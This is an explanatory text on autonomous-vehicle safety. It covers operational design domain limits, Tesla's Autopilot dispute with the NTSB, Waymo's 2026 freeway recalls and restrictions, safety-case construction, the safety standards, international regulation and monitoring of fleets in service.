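When the car is about to leave its ODD, it needs a fallback manoeuvre. At Level 3 the system asks the driver to take over, and at Level 4 it has to reach a safe stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres if the driver gets ten seconds to respond, and stopping gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 330 metres. A fallback that begins when the car detects a car carrier 100 metres ahead is therefore too slow, and only emergency braking will help. The fallback works for limits the car can anticipate, such as nightfall or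 the end of the permitted road.

A car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it. The hard shoulder is usually better, but broken-down trucks and working cranes often stand there, so pulling onto it relies on the same perception system whose weakness led to the limit.

A car can also detect a dangerous condition and respond too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo robotaxis that might slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, all the affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026. The changes made the cars less likely to reach deep water, whether or not they would have stopped for it.

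### When the car has to recognise what it must avoid

Excluding car carriers from the ODD is circular, because the system has to recognise a carrier to detect that it has left the ODD. Suppose it meets 100 carriers and recognises 95. It can apply the rule to those 95, but it could have braked for them anyway. It drives on towards the other 5 because it can't detect that the rule applies. The rule therefore prevents hardly any crashes, but it lets the manufacturer describe those that still happen as outside the ODD.

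The limit can instead be based on something the car can measure without detecting the object, such as darkness, road type, speed or distance from a port. Limits like these also rule out many trips that would not have met an unusual vehicle. In the example, the fleet meets a carrier or crane on an ordinary road once in 50,000 miles. If the rate is the same at night, banning 20-mile motorway trips after dark cancels about 2,500 trips for each encounter avoided.

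Outside information is more precise where it exists. Operators of very large cranes often need a permit for a particular route and time, and a fleet operator could add those details to its map. An ordinary car carrier, however, needs no special permit. A car that detects something odd could also warn the cars behind it, but this requires one car to detect the object.

Run-time monitors can partly avoid the circularity, because they need only enough sensor returns from a car carrier and don't have to recognise it. As with the fusion rules, the system can also respond mildly to weak evidence, for instance by slowing down when there may be a work zone ahead.

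### Tesla, NHTSA and the limits on Autopilot

At the time of the Delray Beach crash, Tesla's owner's manual said Autopilot was designed for limited-access highways without cross traffic. It also warned against using it on city streets, on winding roads with sharp curves, or in bad weather with poor visibility. But the software let drivers switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough. The highway at Delray Beach was outside the stated ODD, as was the one at Williston, where another Tesla went under a trailer in 2016.

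After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards that restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for (H-17-41). It also recommended that NHTSA develop a way to verify that manufacturers do so (H-17-38).

Tesla did not formally answer H-17-41. During the investigation of a later crash in Mountain View, California, it told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive.

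This argument has some merit. The driver of a Level 2 system is responsible for watching the road and can decide that a road is unsuitable. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes ISO 34503 as mainly applicable to Levels 3 and 4. But SAE's taxonomy, which Tesla cited, lists the ODD of a Level 2 system as limited, and Tesla had published its own limits.

The more serious problem is the condition that the driver stays attentive. The NTSB found that people are poor at monitoring automation. In the risk calculation, an attentive driver lowers the chance that a miss leads to a crash, while an ODD limit lowers the number of encounters. A manufacturer that relies entirely on the driver has no other way to reduce the risk when the driver looks away. A map-based limit would have kept Autopilot off in both Florida crashes.

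NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to develop a verification method. It said it would use its powers if it found a trend of safety defects, or incidents in which a system had not performed as designed. That leaves out crashes like the one at Delray Beach, where Autopilot did what its design allowed. In January 2020, the NTSB classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable and was still waiting for Tesla's. It classed the responses of the other five manufacturers (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo) as acceptable.

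NHTSA eventually used its defect powers. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars because Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, might not have strong enough controls to prevent misuse. The update addressed the concern behind H-17-41 by adding checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, but it did not adopt the limit the NTSB had recommended, so drivers could still use Autosteer on other roads. In April 2024, after more crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

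### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Waymo owns its robotaxis and can change where all of them drive within hours. In 2026 it repeatedly restricted where they drove as an interim remedy. The incidents involved closed ramps and lanes, not large objects, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind its November recall. They still show how an ODD limit works while developers look for a fix.

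NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, describes the first cases, in April, when six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo imposed a new restriction the next day.

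Waymo said the errors may have occurred because its software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first explanation is an example of the circularity problem, because a rule against entering closed lanes can't stop a car that doesn't recognise the closure. Waymo therefore switched to a broader rule that the car could check on a map.

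| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter construction lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 driving systems |
| 16 June | Software update begins |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
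| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall over closed freeway lanes |

Waymo's NHTSA filing of 17 June still listed the remedy as future improvements. According to the amended version of 2 July, the update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. The update also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which is the mild response to weak evidence described earlier. Outside the car, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available.

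The problem returned on 5 November, when three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. It said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

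Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets too. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the new closed-lane recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and that the temporary remedy was to remove their ability to use freeways. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other recall that day concerned police hand signals at intersections, and Waymo had already updated the software for it.

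The June update did not eliminate the problem, and we can't tell from the incident counts whether it helped. There were 13 incidents in the April and May groups and 11 in the autumn. The fleet grew in between, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that Waymo expanded its California service area in August. If the cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn period, 11 incidents would be a lower rate than the earlier 13. Comparing the rates would require the freeway mileage for each period or, better, the number of closures the cars passed.

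One drawback for passengers is that avoiding freeways can change a trip's route, length and price, according to Engadget. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars still operate on surface streets. These streets have lower speeds but more cross traffic. The restriction removes almost all of the hazard from closed freeway lanes, but its effect on the hazard from large vehicles depends on whether the benefit of shorter stopping distances outweighs the risk from more crossing trucks.

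A ban also prevents the driverless testing that would show whether a fix works. California will lift its restriction only when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, but the order bans both driverless testing and passenger service on the state's freeways. CBS News reports that Waymo will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Those drivers can stop a car before it enters a closure, and Waymo can study each intervention as a failure without exposing road workers to a driverless car.

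## Deciding on release and checking the decision in service

Once a team has test results, statistical bounds and a restricted operational design domain (ODD), it has to decide whether to release the system. Most developers organise that decision around a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### A safety case for one claim

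Suppose a robotaxi fleet avoids ports, work zones and roads with cross traffic, as in the earlier example. Its developers claim that, within this ODD, the system hits a car carrier or crane at most once in 10 million miles. If the fleet meets 20 of them in its path per million miles, at most one encounter in 200, or 0.5%, may end in a collision. That chance has two parts:

collision chance per encounter = m × c + (1 − m) × r

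Here m is the miss rate (including late reports), c is the chance that a miss leads to a crash, and r is the chance that the car hits an obstacle it reported in time. The team can stay within 0.5% by allowing 0.8% for m, 50% for c and 0.1% for r. The safety case then needs these sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet meets at most 20 carriers and cranes per million miles | Fleet counts, checked by human audit | Next year's routes resemble last year's |
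| The system misses at most 0.8% of them | Required-distance scores from road encounters, plus track tests of rare cases | The tested vehicles represent those on the road |
| At most half of the misses end in a crash | Replays of known misses in a simulator | Misses that nobody noticed are no more dangerous |
| The car hits at most 0.1% of those it reports in time | Closed-loop simulation, track tests with soft copies | Simulated object lists contain realistic errors |
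| The car drives only inside its ODD | Position logs compared with the map | The map is up to date |
| The released software is as good as the tested version | Regression tests | Retraining has not made other objects harder to detect |

The fourth sub-claim covers failures like Cruise's collision with a bus it had detected. Showing that r is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a collision. Most of these can be simulated with little computing, because the planner works from an object list and doesn't need realistic images. But the simulated lists have to include errors, such as one carrier listed as two vehicles.

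Evidence on the miss rate is harder to collect. To show that the rate is below the 0.8% limit, the team needs about 370 encounters without a miss, or about 19 million miles. If it can't defend the assumption that 50% of misses end in a crash (c), it can assume that all of them do, but it then needs about 750 such encounters.

The overall claim also requires every sub-claim to hold. If four statistical claims each have 95% confidence, the whole argument is guaranteed only 80% confidence (1 − 4 × 0.05). Restoring 95% overall requires 98.75% confidence in each claim, which raises the number of encounters needed from 370 to about 550.

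Testing more encounters doesn't help if the test vehicles don't represent those in the service area. Suppose half the carriers there have thin, dark rails that the tests never included, and the system misses 10% of these carriers. The overall miss rate for carriers is then at least 5%, and the fleet hits carriers and cranes at least five times as often as claimed. A reviewer should examine most closely how the team chose its test vehicles.

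### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the older standard for faults, assumes that developers can specify everything a component should do, but nobody can write down what every car carrier looks like in pixels. Hoss and colleagues report the objection that nobody can fully specify a perception system, except by defining its training set, so tests of it are always incomplete.

Under ISO 21448, developers limit the remaining risk, including the risk from unknown scenarios. They set an acceptance criterion, such as one collision in 10 million miles, and derive a validation target from it, such as 550 encounters without a miss. They must also search for triggering conditions, such as poor reflections, that could lead to dangerous behaviour. The release review can end in acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. A system that detects car carriers well only by day might get conditional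 acceptance for daytime use.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the same approach to machine learning. Under it, developers should write safety requirements for the learned component and its data, check that the datasets meet them, and keep monitoring the component after release. For a truck detector, a data requirement might state how many empty car carriers the training set must contain and from which angles, but ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify the number.

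UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. According to Hoss and colleagues, who reviewed an early version, a claim of acceptable perception performance needs at least the false negative and false positive rates as evidence, and other metrics are optional. A single miss rate for all vehicles would seem to satisfy that requirement, although that rate could be low even if the system missed every crane.

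These documents let the developer choose the acceptable rate, the object types and the test methods. This flexibility is reasonable while the technology is changing, but it makes a statement of compliance weak evidence of how well a system detects cranes.

### Choosing the acceptance target

The rate of one collision in 10 million miles was arbitrary. A developer could try to justify such a figure by comparing the system with human drivers, by adopting a fixed rate per hour or mile, or by arguing that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

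A comparison with human drivers is easy to explain, but the result depends on which drivers and roads the developer chooses. The US rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, includes crashes involving drunk drivers, which account for roughly 30% of road deaths. Leaving those deaths out lowers the benchmark to about 0.76, if drunk drivers drive few of the miles. Motorways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so a motorway-only system will look better against an all-road average than against a motorway average. No published human rate exists for car carriers, because nobody counts how often drivers pass one safely.

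A fixed rate is easier to audit. The EU's regulation on automated driving, 2022/1426, suggests one death in 10 million hours as an indicative figure. That is one death in 250 million miles at an average of 25 mph, but one in 810 million at 81 mph (130 km/h). Per mile, an hourly target is over three times as strict at this motorway speed as at 25 mph. A target per mile or per encounter is better for car carriers, because how many a car meets depends mainly on how far it drives.

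"No unreasonable risk" is the usual legal wording. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds it in both the EU regulation and UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping. Both regulations use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU text ties the acceptance criteria to the system's operational design domain (ODD). *Risk Management Core* (2023) treats unreasonable risk as defined by the acceptance criteria, so the developer still has to choose a numerical rate, often from human crash data.

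The wording of a criterion can still require more than its numerical target. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) notes that tolerability criteria often accept a hazard only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Under such a rule, a developer that could halve its crane collisions by adding a cheap radar would have to add it, even if the system already met its target.

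### When the average hides a reliable failure

A system can beat human drivers by a wide margin and still hit every crane boom it meets. Here is an invented example:

| Per 10 million miles | Human drivers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Booms hanging across the lane | 1 | 1 |
| Collisions with booms | 0.01 | 1 |
| Other serious crashes | 20 | 8 |
| All serious crashes | 20.01 | 9 |

The system has 55% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so it would pass any target based on the total.

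There is a good argument for releasing it anyway. Suppose a fix takes six months, in which the fleet would drive 50 million miles. People driving those miles would have about 100 serious crashes, compared with 45 for the system. Waiting would prevent 5 collisions with booms but cause about 60 other crashes. The people hurt in those crashes matter as much as those hit by booms, even though nobody can point to a known defect that injured them.

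This argument assumes that robotaxi trips replace human driving mile for mile and the estimate of 8 other crashes is right. A failure that happens every time is a reason to doubt the estimate, because a system that hits every boom may also miss other high, thin obstacles that the team hasn't thought to test. The risk also falls partly on people who gain nothing from the service, such as crane crews. According to the 2025 review of regulation, it is unclear how developers can consider anything beyond net accident statistics in practice.

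Release and delay are also rarely the only options. If the fleet avoids roads with known crane work, it might prevent four of the five boom collisions and lose 2% of its trips. Total crashes, including those on the lost trips that people drive themselves instead, would fall from 45 to about 42. Someone who cares only about total harm should therefore prefer the restriction to an unrestricted release.

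The 2020 paper on pass-fail criteria describes a two-step decision that suits this problem. A system that fails a prescriptive test is rejected, and one that passes goes on to the overall risk assessment. A team could require timely detection of a low boom in 29 out of 29 track runs, then apply its average target. The prescriptive step only covers objects that someone has listed, so for unknown objects the team has to rely on the average and on what it learns in service.

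The UN rules on automated driving allow such an approach because they set two conditions. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. A regulator could accept that the system in the table performs better than human drivers and still find its risk of hitting booms unreasonable.

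### What Waymo and Aurora publish

Waymo has published the kinds of criteria it uses to review a software release, including predicted collision risk and results from simulated conflicts. In some collision-avoidance tests, it compares the system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the road, which is a stricter benchmark than the average driver.

Aurora's published safety case framework divides its main claim into five parts: its trucks must be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The company said it had completed the safety case for its route between Dallas and Houston before it began driverless runs there in 2025.

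Outsiders can examine the structure of these arguments and look for missing hazards. They can also compare reported crashes with human crash rates in the same cities if the company publishes its mileage. But they can't tell from the frameworks how many car carriers a team tested or what miss rate it accepted, which are the most important details for a claim about unusual vehicles such as cranes.

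### What the law requires before deployment

The new UN rules require a manufacturer to have a safety management system and present a safety case, with evidence from simulation, controlled tests and real-world driving (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Japan's representative said the draft rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

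Manufacturers also have some freedom in applying the human benchmark. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have them explain how they define a competent and careful driver, and would not presume that any one approach is better. One company could use crash statistics and another a simulated driver, and their results for car carriers might not be comparable.

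The same rules have different legal effects in different countries. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted on identical texts under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The text under that agreement is still pending as Regulation No. 185. The US, Canada and China backed the text under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then follows its own national process and can give written notice that it is unable to adopt the rules.

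When NHTSA published that notice in January 2026, the US had no federal approval step for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet existing safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. Some states require permits, and California used its powers to bar Waymo from freeways.

The EU requires type approval for automated driving systems. The European Commission states in regulation 2022/1426 that these systems are too complex to assess by performance requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A 2026 amendment widened the regulation's scope and aligned several definitions with the UN rules.

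The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national system of authorisation and licensing, but Gardner notes that much of it still depends on secondary legislation. He expects the UK to follow the UN rules on technical requirements.

China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run simulation, field and road tests during development. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* adds that approval involves a review of the company, an audit of its safety file and confirmatory tests by a third party. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

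China is also revising its Road Traffic Safety Law. The draft would require systems to be tested for compliance with traffic rules before approval and let authorities suspend unsafe ones, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that warns it is not authoritative.

An official test will reveal a weakness with car carriers only if it includes a carrier or something similar, and even detailed test rules may not include one. According to Hoss and colleagues, the perception tests in the UN regulation on Level 3 lane keeping check the sensors' field of view with small targets such as pedestrians and two-wheelers. That is a sensible test of range, but a system could pass it and still miss a trailer.

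An audit can find the weakness if the auditor asks which car carriers the team tested. China combines audits with independent tests, which gives two chances to catch the problem, while the US federal system mostly relies on finding it after release. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules a beginning and cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

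### Warning signs in service

After release, the team has to check whether the assumptions in its safety case still hold. Proposed UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs separates safety performance indicators, which monitor the driving system, from key performance indicators, which monitor the company's safety management. For example, the rate of late detections is a safety performance indicator, while the time engineers take to review each one is a key performance indicator.

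Late detections are useful for monitoring because they are more common than crashes. Suppose the fleet drives 10 million miles a month and meets 200 carriers and cranes. The team counts every detection that comes too late or with less than a second to spare, and normally finds 6 a month. It sets an alarm at 12, which chance alone would trigger in about 2% of months. If a software update triples the rate to 18, the alarm goes off within a month about 95% of the time.

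Counting crashes would reveal the same change much more slowly. If the expected number rises from 1 a month to 3, an alarm with the same 2% false-warning rate has to be set at 4 crashes in a month, and it would go off in only about 35% of months.

The count can also fall when the system gets worse. If an update makes the system miss a dark carrier that it used to report late, the system appears to have improved. The team therefore still needs the methods described earlier for finding silent misses.

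The team should decide before release what each warning will trigger, because a pause costs money and managers will be tempted to explain a warning away. Its rules could look like this:

| Warning | Response |
|---|---|
| 12 late detections in a month | Lower the speed limit and review every case |
| 250 encounters in a month instead of 200 | Recalculate the risk and add no new routes |
| One collision with a carrier or crane | Stop using similar roads until the team knows which stage failed |
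| A second collision with the same cause | Suspend the service |

At the claimed rate, this fleet could have one collision a month, so the third rule might apply every few weeks. A rate that seems low for one car can be hard to defend for a large fleet, so the team may have to tighten its claim.

### Checking each fix

Before releasing an update, the team should replay its stored encounters, including every past failure, and compare the results with those of the old version. If the update changes how the car brakes or steers, the team also needs closed-loop tests.

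A rule that forbids any newly missed vehicle would block most updates. If retraining causes a new miss in 0.1% of encounters, roughly at random, an update has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 replays without one. The team could instead forbid new misses within the required distance for car carriers and cranes, and have engineers examine the rest. It should also compare detection distances. If the old version first reported an empty carrier at 140 metres and the new one does so at 100, both may pass at 69 mph, but the new version exceeds the required distance by only 5 metres.

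After an update passes, a developer can release it to a small part of the fleet first, but this gathers evidence slowly. In this example, if 5% of the cars receive the update, together they meet about 10 carriers and cranes a month. That is enough to reveal a serious fault, such as missing half of them, but far too few to confirm a miss rate below 0.8%.

### What the public can see

NHTSA's crash-reporting order gives the public some information about failures in the US, but not about near misses. The forms record the other vehicle under a broad type such as heavy truck, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the description of the crash confidential. So readers may not be able to tell whether the truck was a car carrier or whether two crashes involved the same software.

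The UN rules require manufacturers to tell regulators more. Gardner says that manufacturers must report system failures as well as safety-related incidents, and that vehicles must store safety-relevant data. Whether the public sees any of this will depend on national practice. To check the claim of one collision in 10 million miles, outsiders would need three figures that the US order does not collect: the fleet's mileage, the number of carriers and cranes it met, and how many of those it reported late.
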